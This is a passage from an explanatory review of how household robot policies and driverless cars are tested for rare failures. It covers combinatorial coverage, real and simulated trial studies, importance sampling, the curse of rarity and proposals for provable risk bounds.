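| 8 | 583 | 277 | 523 | 171 | 407 |
| 10 | 4,279 | 345 | 773 | 224 | 637 |

From depth 4 to depth 10, the number of well-formed tasks grew 158-fold, while the number of possible tasks grew 14-fold and the number of tests for pairwise coverage 9-fold. At depth 10, only 8 per cent of the well-formed tasks were possible. Counting impossible tasks greatly overstates the testing required.

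Removing impossible tasks slows the growth, but it probably remains exponential. Suppose a kitchen contains one door that the robot can open or close and one apple that it can move between two surfaces. The robot then always has at least two possible next steps, so there are at least 2^n possible tasks of n steps. The table covers too few depths to show the long-run rate. The number of possible tasks rises sharply between depths 6 and 8 but by only a quarter between 8 and 10, presumably because extra rules add the most tasks when they allow another whole step.

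Pairwise coverage also cuts the number of tests less here than in the ten-factor kitchen, where a covering array of 24 tests replaces about a million. At depth 10 it reduces 773 configurations to 224, and three-way coverage reduces them only to 637. Li and colleagues point out that a full set that is already small leaves little to cut. The task rules probably also limit the reduction, because they restrict which values can appear together and therefore how many new pairs each test can cover.

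Li and colleagues ran GR00T only on the 25 configurations at depth 4, which include tasks such as opening the microwave door. For each one, an optimiser varied the details of the starting scene, in up to five scenarios, to make the robot perform as badly as possible. It found a failure in 22 of the 25, each within a single iteration. In one, the robot failed to pick up an apple it was supposed to put in a drawer.

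The optimiser looks for bad runs, and one is enough to fail a configuration, so 88 per cent is not the share of runs in which the robot fails. But the optimiser found bad runs so quickly that failures must have been common. The three passes are weak evidence of reliability. Even five randomly chosen runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

When failures are this common, the growth in the number of long tasks hardly matters yet. There is little point in testing whether a robot can open, fill and start a microwave if it still struggles to open the door. The growing number of long tasks makes validation harder once the robot does single steps reliably and most of its remaining failures occur in longer sequences.

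### Mapping three factors on a real robot

Tests on physical robots avoid doubts about the simulator but take much longer. For *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real trials of π0, a policy from Physical Intelligence. They first fine-tuned it on 120 to 160 demonstrations of each of three tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside.

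The researchers varied three factors and held the others constant. The object could be in any of 121 positions on a grid, the table at any of three heights, and the main camera in any of three places, which makes 1,089 combinations. The arm could not reach some positions, and in the third task the objects could not overlap. That left 804 combinations for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. At about a minute each, the trials took roughly 39 hours.

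Liao and colleagues tested whether a tester could draw nearly the same map of the robot's performance from 100 trials per task. In their best method, four small neural networks learn to predict the robot's score from the object position, table height and camera position. The tester first trains the networks on 30 random trials. A program then picks the combination for which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, because a trial there will show that some of them are wrong. The tester runs that trial, retrains the networks and repeats until all 100 trials are used.

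Methods of this kind typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. They saved 50 to 65 trials on a measure that also accounts for how realistic the predicted uncertainty is. Liao and colleagues calculated both savings from the stored results of the full campaign, without running the robot again. They had run each combination only once, on the grounds that the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a trial.

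A full map grows just as fast however well the trials are chosen. A fourth factor with three values would raise the total from about 800 trials per task to 2,400, and a fifth to 7,200. The number of well-chosen trials could grow much more slowly, depending on how the factors combine. Liao and colleagues found that the factors' effects on the score were roughly additive, so the loss from an unfamiliar camera position and an unfamiliar table height together was about the sum of the separate losses. If that held for all ten kitchen factors with four values each, a tester would need to estimate only 31 numbers, one for a baseline and three for each factor, instead of a million.

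Additive effects would also make it easier to predict failures that occur only when many small difficulties coincide, such as the robot dropping the bowl under seven conditions at once. Recording only passes and failures gives no warning of these failures, but a tester who grades each run, as Liao and colleagues did, can measure how much each condition worsens performance and use those measurements to predict them.

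The additive pattern did not hold everywhere. The table below gives average scores out of 6 for the pot task, from 218 combinations with the object on the left half of the table. The policy had trained with both table heights and both camera positions.

| Table height | Camera behind | Camera on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |

Moving the camera reduced the score by 0.23 points at the higher table, and lowering the table reduced it by 0.63 with the camera behind. If the effects were additive, making both changes would have reduced the score by 0.86 points, to 3.20, but the actual score was 1.00. A tester who changed one factor at a time from the best condition would have missed this weakness, but pairwise testing would have found it.

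Liao and colleagues also gave the policy extra demonstrations of the combinations it had failed on, then repeated all the trials. The average score rose, but scores fell on a few combinations, which supports Koopman's warning about software updates.

### Many laboratories, no fixed conditions

*RoboArena*, by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), let evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own scenes and tasks instead of working from a fixed list of factors. All of them used the same type of robot arm. For each test, a central server picked two of seven policies at random, and the evaluator ran both from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which they were. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which one performed better.

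The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons. To check the ranking these produced, they also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 runs in total, and ranked all seven by average score. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check somewhat favours *RoboArena*, because its comparisons used the same tasks as the reference ranking, while the conventional test used different ones.

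One hundred comparisons is a small number for hundreds of instructions in dozens of scenes. This fits the statistical argument that varied conditions do not by themselves raise the number of trials needed to estimate an average. But ranking seven policies that differ clearly is much easier than showing that one of them rarely fails. The evaluators also chose whatever tasks seemed suitable, so the mix of tasks doesn't match that of any home. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that the tasks can become harder as policies improve. This is useful for comparing policies, but it means that the scores cannot be used to estimate residual risk.

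The policies coped fairly well with different lighting, backgrounds and camera views. They were better at moving objects than at using tools, handling cloth or following instructions with several steps. A language model compiled a report on the strongest policy from the evaluators' notes. The report includes a failure that matters for safety, in which the robot moved after being instructed to do absolutely nothing.

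Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to change one condition at a time. If a policy fails in a dim, cluttered office, nobody can tell from that run whether the light, the clutter or something else caused the failure. They regard *RoboArena* as a complement to smaller controlled studies.

### New combinations of familiar words

*Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of which words in an instruction a policy uses. Its instructions follow one pattern, as in "Grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table". Six verbs, six sizes, six colours, six objects and five positions give 6,480 possible instructions.

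The study varied the five factors two at a time rather than testing every instruction. For each pair of factors, it trained policies on demonstrations in which each value of one factor appeared with only one value of the other. A policy might see only red cubes, yellow spheres, blue cups and so on, which are 6 of the 36 combinations of colour and object. The study then tested the policies in simulation on the missing combinations, with 400 runs per policy for each of the ten pairs of factors, or 24,000 runs across six policies.

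Some tests gave the robot impossible instructions, such as grasping a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star meant that the policy was following colour, and reaching for the cup meant that it was following object type. In runs where it reached for one or the other, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the successor to π0, followed colour about 79 per cent of the time. Colour ranked first or joint first overall for all six policies, and size ranked last for five.

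The differences were less regular than the ranking suggests. For instance, when colour competed with the verb, five of the six policies favoured colour only slightly. An AI model classified the outcomes from video, and it agreed with human judges in 89 per cent of the 80 runs they checked.

This result matters for test design because a policy that relies on such a shortcut will look competent as long as the familiar pairs appear together. If every small cup in the training and test kitchens is blue and no large cup is, a robot asked for a small cup can ignore size and still pick the right one by colour. A covering array for pairs would include a large blue cup and expose the mistake, provided the tester had listed size and colour as factors.

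Qi and colleagues then asked how many combinations a policy has to see in training. Covering every combination would take 6,480, the product of the number of values for each factor, while changing one factor at a time would take 29, their sum. The number of combinations their method uses grows in proportion to the sum. It concentrates on the factors that policies tend to overlook and adds some demonstrations in which several factors change together. They tested it on a real robot arm with GR00T N1.7, using three tasks with 16 possible instructions and 100 demonstrations each. Their method succeeded in 54, 63 and 67 per cent of trials, compared with 38, 50 and 48 per cent for random selection. On the one task where they also tried covering all 16 instructions, their partial coverage did better, probably because full coverage left too few demonstrations of each instruction.

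Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the robot's surroundings in *Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization*. If learning to handle one factor takes N demonstrations, handling K factors in every combination could take N^K. They argue that many physical factors vary independently, so a policy that learns each one separately might need only about N × K. Their system trains a small add-on network for each factor, then learns how to blend the networks.

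In simulation, the system succeeded in 54 per cent of runs with one to five factors changed, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. But the last stage of training used demonstrations in which several factors changed at once, so the experiment does not show that learning each factor separately is enough. In a real pick-and-place task, the system succeeded in 42 of 60 trials. In the hardest condition, which combined a new camera position, a new table surface and unfamiliar object positions, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

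Both teams' work suggests that the cost of training need not grow exponentially with the number of factors, but this doesn't automatically reduce the cost of testing. A policy trained on 12 of 16 combinations may handle the other four, but a tester still has to check, and at least a third of the attempts on the real robot failed.

### Carrying over to places the robot has not seen

A new home changes many factors at once, including some that nobody has listed. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) therefore treats each real environment as a whole. The researchers collected demonstrations of two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, in 32 environments. They trained separate policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them, then tested each policy in eight new environments, five times per environment.

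Scores in new environments rose with the number of training environments, roughly following a *power law*, in which each doubling of the number of environments closes about the same fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Policies handled new objects more easily than new environments. After training on 8 objects, they scored above 0.8 out of 1 on unfamiliar ones, and after 32 they scored above 0.9. For two other tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies to succeed about 90 per cent of the time with new objects in eight new environments.

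Under a power law, the number of objects needed grows much more slowly than under exponential growth, but high reliability still requires very many. As a rough illustration, if the shortfall were 0.2 with 8 objects and 0.1 with 32, it would halve each time the number of objects quadrupled. Reducing it to 0.01 would then take 3,200 objects, and reducing it to 0.0001 would take 32 million. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and the scores measure partial progress as well as failure, but it suggests that collecting more variety will not by itself produce a robot that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

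*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) explains why variety matters more than volume. It divides the situations a robot meets into those that its training covered and those that it did not. Overall success is the average of the success rates in the two groups, weighted by how often each occurs. If K people or organisations contribute training data independently, and each has a probability q(s) of covering situation s, the expected share of use that remains uncovered is

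the sum over all s of P(s) × (1 − q(s))^K,

where P(s) is how often the situation occurs in use. A situation that one contributor in ten covers has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being absent after 50 contributors. One that only a single contributor in a thousand covers has a 95 per cent chance of being absent. More data from the same 50 contributors helps little, because K stays the same. As with the missing mass, a long tail of rare situations keeps the uncovered share high.

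*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to run a robot policy in unfamiliar homes. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web. The policy first predicts the next step in words, such as "pick up the cutting board", and then predicts the movements needed to carry it out. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, in sequences lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

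Black and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They consider it infeasible to cover all the plausible situations in a job like cleaning a kitchen by collecting more robot data, so they rely on transferring knowledge from other sources. Their result establishes that a robot can do long household tasks in a new home, but judging whether it does so reliably requires knowing its failure rate over many homes.

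Results of evaluations in 2026 differed greatly depending on what had changed since training. *WLA³* (2026) tested policies on a real robot in six tasks they had been trained on through demonstrations, varying the object placement, lighting and background. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested humanoid policies under harder conditions, where both the tasks and the scenes were new.

Two other papers used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to control a robot directly. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested it on ten tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboLab, which provides no training data for them. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, another benchmark. The table includes the towel and charger result for comparison.

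| Test | Policy | Success | Failures per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboLab tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 200 |
| Ten RoboLab tasks | π0.5 | 36% | 6,400 |
| Towels and chargers in eight new environments | one policy per task | about 90% | about 1,000 |
| Six trained tasks with new placement, lighting and background | best policy | 81.9% | 1,810 |
| Six trained tasks with new placement, lighting and background | π0.5 | 66.2% | 3,380 |
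| RoboDojo | GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 7,750 |
| New humanoid tasks in new scenes | best policy | 15.5% | 8,450 |

The same policy can do well on one test and badly on another. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on RoboLab but in fewer than a quarter on RoboDojo, where its average was still higher than that of the best public robot policy. Its RoboDojo results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time on one task where no public policy reached 1 per cent, but never succeeded on another where the best public policy had a 90 per cent success rate.

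*MESA* (2026) tested π0.5 in an unfamiliar simulated setting without further training, and the policy completed under 2 per cent of the intermediate steps. That result may reflect the simulator more than the policy's ability in real rooms, and *MESA* draws no conclusion about real-world performance. A success rate therefore depends on the test as well as the policy, and it can support a safety argument for homes only if the test resembles homes.

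Another difference between tests and homes is that a simulator can pause while a robot's model computes, but a child in a kitchen will keep moving. *MESA* also tried a related OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as a robot controller, and the model typically computed for 13 times as long as the simulated movement lasted.

### Whether tested homes can stand for the rest

A maker could test in a modest sample of homes if performance varied little between homes and changed gradually with each condition. Trials in the same home would then be only weakly correlated. In the earlier example of 50 trials in each of 20 homes, suppose the robot succeeds in 90 per cent of runs on average. If the success rate in a typical home differs from that average by 5 percentage points, the 1,000 trials estimate the average about as precisely as 420 independent trials would. If the typical difference is 15 points, they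 are equivalent to about 75.

Gradual change would also let a tester predict the result in an untested condition from results in similar ones. Some evidence suggests this can work. Using 100 trials, the prediction networks of Liao and colleagues accurately estimated average scores for object positions, table heights and camera views that were absent from the policy's training. But the new table height and camera position each lay between two used in training. A table lower than any in the training data would be a harder test.

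Sensitivity to the camera's position is some of the stronger evidence that a robot's performance doesn't carry over smoothly from one setting to another. Liao and colleagues found that their robot's score depended most on the object's position, slightly less on the camera's position and least on the table's height. They caution that this ranking depends on the size of each change, since they moved the camera about 2.5 feet but the table only an inch. In Zhang and colleagues' trials on real robots, two standard policies succeeded in about half of the runs with a changed camera position. When the objects were also in unfamiliar positions, one policy succeeded in 1 of 5 trials and the other in none.

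These findings seem to conflict with *RoboArena*, where handling varied camera views was one of the policies' strengths. The difference probably comes from training. The *RoboArena* policies learned from a large dataset recorded in many places, while Liao and colleagues used only two camera positions in their policies' final training. If training is the cause, a maker can reduce the sensitivity with more varied data, but only for conditions that somebody thinks to vary. A household robot usually carries its own cameras, which avoids the problem of misplaced cameras, but a knock to the camera or a different counter height would still change its view.

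The power law describes only an average over environments. An average success rate of 90 per cent could mean that the robot never works in one home out of ten. A test in twenty homes would probably reveal that, but it would probably miss a kind of home that makes up 1 per cent of the market. Experiments so far have used few places. Even if a robot had worked perfectly in eight randomly chosen environments, the result would support only the claim that it fails in no more than 31 per cent of environments. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a larger experiment on picking up objects, with ten trials in each of 25 combinations of scene and object, and further evaluations at three outside institutions. Perfect results in all 25 combinations would lower the limit to 11 per cent.

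### Task success and harm

These studies mainly measure whether the robot completes its task. Even the best result in the table above, 49 successes in 50 trials, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent, roughly 900 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for dropped bowls. Most of the other failure rates are higher still.

A robot can fail at a task without harming anyone, for example by freezing in front of a closed drawer. It can also complete a task and cause harm, as with the metal bowl in the microwave. The task failure rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on residual risk, and a maker cannot convert one into the other without knowing what happened in each run.

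The scoring rarely records whether a failure was harmless. In the trials by Liao and colleagues, a collision could trigger the arm's emergency stop and end the run, but the scale measured only how far the robot got with the task. A run that ended in a collision could receive the same score as one in which the arm stopped harmlessly at the same point. None of the studies that varied chosen factors varied whether a person was present.

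*RoboArena* includes a safety check to protect the equipment. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it on a few tasks and steps in if it is about to damage the robot. This is sensible, but it removes some of the dangerous behaviour that a safety study would count.

Researchers could learn more about harm by reviewing the video that *RoboArena* stores of each run and counting collisions, broken objects and near misses. They would find some, since the report on the strongest policy lists collisions with cabinets and shelves among its common failures. Even if a policy had none in its 612 runs, that would only support an upper limit of about 1 in 200 on its rate of harm, and only for the tasks and rooms that the evaluators happened to choose.

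## Testing in simulation to reach rare failures sooner

Simulation can help find harmful failures that a few hundred real trials would miss, because simulated accidents hurt no one and a company can run as many copies of the robot as it can pay for. But a failure that is rare in real kitchens is just as rare in a simulator that copies them faithfully.

Suppose a kitchen robot causes harm once in a million uses. In 100 million random simulated runs, a tester would see about 100 failures. A count of 100 typically varies by about its square root, 10, so the estimated rate would be accurate to within about 10 per cent. If each run takes a minute, 100 million runs take 190 years on one computer, or ten weeks on a thousand. The zero-failure rule needs only 3 million runs, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate.

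### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator than in life, then correcting the result. Suppose a small child reaches across the counter in 1 of every 10,000 uses. The robot hurts the child in 1 of every 100 of those uses and never fails otherwise, so its residual risk is one in a million. The tester takes four steps:

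1. Choose a new distribution G over scenarios, here one in which the child reaches across the counter in half of all runs.
2. Draw scenarios from G and run them. In 20,000 runs, the child reaches across in about 10,000, and the robot fails in about 100.
3. Give each failure the weight P(x)/G(x), where P(x) is how often scenario x comes up in use and G(x) is how often it comes up in the test. Here the weight is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000.
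4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including the safe ones. This gives 100 × 1/5,000 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million.

As a formula, with f(x) equal to 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a safe one,

R ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x) P(x)/G(x) over the n runs.

The tester has seen 100 failures in 20,000 runs. Ordinary testing would take 100 million runs to produce that many, so the estimate is just as accurate with 5,000 times fewer runs.

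How much testing this saves depends on G. An ideal G would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use, but choosing it would require knowing every failure beforehand. So testers use a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in for the robot, to guess where the failures are.

A wrong guess can make the robot seem safer than it is. Suppose the robot also drops a thin glass bowl whenever glare hits it at a certain angle, which happens once in a million uses, and the surrogate doesn't share this weakness. The true risk is then two in a million, but the 20,000 runs would almost certainly include no such glare, so the tester would report one in a million with a narrow margin of error.

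### Traffic that learns to challenge a driverless car

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published the best-known use of this idea in *Nature*. They trained the simulated vehicles around a driverless car to put it in danger far more often than ordinary drivers do.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes how to choose what the other vehicles do. A model estimates how likely each possible action is to lead to a crash. The simulator multiplies this estimate by the action's natural probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard once in 1,000 moments, and a crash follows 1 time in 10 when it does and 1 time in 100,000 when it does not. In the simulator, that vehicle would brake hard about 91 per cent of the time.

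The model has to learn these crash probabilities from data that contains very few crashes. The 2023 study used *dense reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and here the reward is for a crash. The dense version removes the long stretches of driving in which nothing dangerous happens and joins the remaining moments, so the model can connect each crash to the decisions that led to it.

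The team then drove a real car on an urban and a highway test track in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the miles needed for testing by 99.99 per cent, or a factor of 10,000. The speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times across the team's experiments. A 10,000-fold reduction would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 27,500, although their figure concerns deaths, which are much rarer than crashes.

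Testing a real car among virtual vehicles avoids relying on a simulation of how the car steers and brakes. But the car's cameras cannot see the virtual vehicles, so the test gives little evidence about whether the car would detect a white truck against a bright sky.

Yang and colleagues, including Feng, have since warned that the earlier method can underestimate a car's crash rate if the car has weaknesses that the surrogate lacks. Their version uses several surrogates with different weaknesses and, as results come in, gives more influence to those that best match the car. In simulated overtaking manoeuvres, it was more efficient than both natural-traffic testing and the earlier method.

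### How the number of factors returns through the weights

The number of simulation runs needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of factors whose frequencies a tester changes. When factors are independent, a scenario's weight is the product of one ratio for each changed factor, and every badly chosen ratio makes the weights more uneven.

Suppose bright and dim light are equally common in use and make no difference to the robot, but the tester wrongly suspects dim light and draws it in 70 per cent of runs. A failure in dim light is then weighted by the ratio 0.5/0.7, and a failure in bright light by 0.5/0.3. The estimate is still correct on average, but a few heavily weighted failures influence it more. This raises its variance by a factor of about 1.2, so the tester needs 1.2 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy. With k such mistakes, the factor is 1.2^k.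 The table shows how much of a 10,000-fold speed-up would remain.

| Factors changed badly | Runs multiplied by | Remaining speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 5,800 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 38 | 260 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 1.1 |

A traffic scenario can easily have more than fifty factors, because every decision by every vehicle can count as one. Ten vehicles that each make one decision a second make 600 in a minute. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) note that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios because the variance grows so much. They add that many methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

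The exponent counts only the factors whose frequencies the tester changes. A factor left at its natural frequency has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't increase the number of runs. The Michigan method keeps the exponent small by controlling only the critical variables at critical moments, such as one vehicle's decision to cut in, and leaving the rest of the traffic to behave naturally. If a tester changes 3 of 50 factors, even badly, the number of runs grows by a factor of 1.7, compared with 9,100 if all 50 are changed that badly. As with covering arrays, testing stays manageable if failures depend on a few factors, but here the tester also needs to know which ones.

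### The curse of rarity

Dangerous events are so rare in driving that most of the data for training and testing driverless cars contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. It gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. They mention the large number of variables in traffic as part of the problem, but their theorem depends only on how rare the events are.

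The theorem concerns how a neural network learns in training, by adjusting its parameters in the average direction calculated from a batch of examples. If only one example in a million involves danger, the other 999,999 may add random noise without helping to find the correct direction. Liu and Feng define the rarity r as minus the base-10 logarithm of the event's probability, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. They prove that estimating the direction from all the data gives at least 10^r times the variance of using only the dangerous examples. The proof assumes that the safe examples cancel out on average and that dangerous examples typically have no more effect than safe ones. Liu and Feng regard these assumptions as approximately true early in training.

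They describe this as exponential growth with rarity, and He and colleagues repeat the description, but the growth is exponential only in r, which is a logarithm. Since 10^r is one divided by the event's probability, halving the frequency of dangerous events doubles the variance, just as it doubles the number of trials under the zero-failure rule. Nothing in the result grows exponentially with the number of environment factors.

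Rarity can therefore be a problem even with few factors, though it is easier to handle then. Offshore platforms, for example, are simple enough for engineers to calculate the probability of rare failures directly, according to He and colleagues. Perception in traffic is at the other extreme. According to Liu and Feng, common objects can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual techniques for unbalanced data work only for ratios below about a thousand to one.

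### Proving that risk is below a threshold

Faster rare-event tests help certification only if their results support a definite claim. In their proposal for *provable probabilistic safety*, He and colleagues aim to prove that residual risk lies below a set threshold. Feng is also the corresponding author of this proposal, so it comes partly from the researchers who developed the fast testing methods it relies on.

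*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how likely it is, in normal traffic, that the time left before a collision falls below a safety limit. It uses this measure instead of trying to verify that the car behaves correctly, because people can disagree about what is correct. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind.

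The thresholds that He and colleagues cite differ greatly. For manipulation robots, the threshold is 1 failure in 10,000 items. For aircraft, it is 1 in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to support under the zero-failure rule. For driverless cars, it is a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population", which half the respondents in a survey would accept. That rate isn't tied to distance, so a tester would need to know how much people drive to convert it into miles.

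He and colleagues consider simulated testing unreliable by itself because it can seriously underestimate risk, and real-world testing too expensive and dangerous to do at scale. As they also think full proof impractical for complex robots, their proposal combines the approaches by dividing the work into four subproblems:

1. Find a region of scenarios in which mathematical proof can rule out harm altogether.
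2. Estimate the failure rate in the remaining scenarios by simulation, and bound the error that comes from running a limited number of them.
3. Bound the error that arises because the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one.
4. Bound the error that arises because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones.

They prove that the real risk outside the safe region is at most the simulated failure rate plus these three errors. The invented figures below show how the sum works for a threshold of 100 failures per million uses.

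| Failures per million uses | Familiar homes | A new kind of home, same simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | 20 | 20 |
| Error from limited runs | 10 | 10 |
| Error in the simulated robot | 25 | 25 |
| Error in the simulated surroundings | 30 | 60 |
| Upper limit on the real rate | 85 | 115 |

The robot passes in familiar homes but not in the new kind, although its software and simulated results are the same. More simulated runs would not make it pass there, because even unlimited runs would remove only the 10 in the second row. The maker has to measure the gap in the new homes and improve the simulator.

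Proving part of the problem safe makes simulation more efficient but helps less with the gap. If the proven region covers 99 per cent of use, all the simulated runs can go to the other 1 per cent, making each equivalent to 100 ordinary runs. But in the calculation by He and colleagues, the other two errors stay the same, because scenarios that never end in harm did not contribute to them. He and colleagues mainly list promising techniques for bounding the errors. They also accept that a maker has to repeat the verification after each software update, a problem for which they know of no effective practical solution.

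DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a three-stage statistical procedure in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The tester first looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, using a surrogate model that predicts the results of untested scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is. Next, the tester draws some runs from the dangerous region and the rest from natural conditions. Finally, the tester weights the results and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 per cent. DNV reports that this procedure gave tighter limits than plain random testing for a car using cruise control to follow another vehicle and for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights.

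Including some runs under natural conditions protects against a bad surrogate. If half the runs are natural, every scenario is at least half as common in the test as in use, so no weight can exceed 2. The test then needs at most twice as many runs as plain random testing, even if G is a poor choice with 50 badly changed factors.

The speed-up of several thousand times applies only to hazards that the tester can already locate. If the 10,000 natural runs in the kitchen robot's 20,000-run test included no failures caused by glare or anything else that the surrogate missed, the tester could conclude from the zero-failure rule only that such failures occur in at most 3 in 10,000 runs. That is 300 times the risk the tester set out to measure. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million natural runs.

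### Using real trials to correct simulated ones

DNV's guarantee holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough. One way to relax that condition is to run some scenarios both in simulation and in reality, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the results of the simulation-only runs. Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 60 per cent of many runs, and in the paired trials the real robot succeeds 8 percentage points more often. The corrected estimate is 68 per cent. Even if the simulator is inaccurate, this estimate is right on average as long as the pairs are a random sample of the conditions in question.

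*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The team built a simulated copy of each object from a single photograph. Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations and at least several hundred additional simulated ones. The team then calculated how many real evaluations would have given an equally precise result without simulation.

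| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a single task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The saving is useful but small compared with the factors of thousands from importance sampling. With π0, it levelled off within 5,000 additional simulated runs, even when the team added up to 50,000, because the 60 real comparisons limited how precisely the team could measure the simulator's error.

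A standard formula gives the maximum number of real trials that such a correction can save. If the correlation between paired scores is ρ, a tester with unlimited simulation still needs 1 − ρ² times as many real trials for the same precision. A correlation of 0.72 can therefore save at most about half of them, and saving 99 out of 100 would require a correlation of 0.995. Even when Badithela and colleagues compared two versions of their own simulator that differed in lighting, the correlation was only about 0.97.

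The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that the simulator can predict rare failures. Once the researchers removed the hardest starting position, π0 succeeded more often, and the simulator could no longer predict which of the remaining trials would go badly. Much of the agreement between simulated and real results had come from the large gap between the hard position and the easier ones. A robot ready for sale should already handle the obviously hard conditions, so its remaining failures may be the kind this simulator could not predict.

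### How closely simulators match real robots

Physics-based simulators need a digital model of every object, but soft materials and people are hard to model. A newer kind of simulator uses a video model to generate the images a robot's cameras would capture as the robot moves. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted Veo 2, a model that makes videos from text, to predict four camera views from the current images and the robot's planned movements.

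The team compared eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The team then used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to handle. They recreated these edited scenes in the real world. In all, the study included more than 1,600 real trials.

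For the strongest version, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would affect success most, followed by the background and then soft toys. The correlation between real and simulated success rates across these changes was 0.86. The videos also showed why new objects caused trouble. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a more familiar banana. The simulator was less useful for ranking the versions on new objects, because all of them did badly.

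The team also looked for unsafe behaviour, which most experiments on real robots leave out. They generated scenes with hazards such as a knife or a person in the workspace, and gave instructions that were ambiguous without the image, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. Some of the unsafe behaviour from simulation also occurred when they recreated the scene with a real robot. But each simulated run in the main comparison lasted only eight seconds, which is too short to show harm that develops slowly, such as a blanket catching fire on a heater.

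The robotics company X Square Robot used physics-based simulation in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers tuned the simulated arms to follow real movements to within millimetres, recreated eight real tasks, and then tested a policy trained only on real demonstrations.

| Tasks | Correlation for task progress | Correlation for full success |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks | 0.99 | 0.96 |
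| All eight, including three precision tasks | 0.84 | 0.74 |

With only eight tasks, a measured correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.97. The individual tasks are more informative. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real trials but never in simulation, where a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the policy in a situation it had never seen. Its success rates for putting a spoon in a bowl were closer, at 100 per cent in real trials and 80 per cent in simulation, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while in a typical simulated run it needed about ten tries.

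In both studies, robots succeeded less often in simulation than in reality. An error in this direction is safe when estimating task success, but not necessarily when estimating harm. A simulated robot that never grasps a glass bowl also never carries it over a child's head, so the simulation can miss a danger that the more capable real robot creates.

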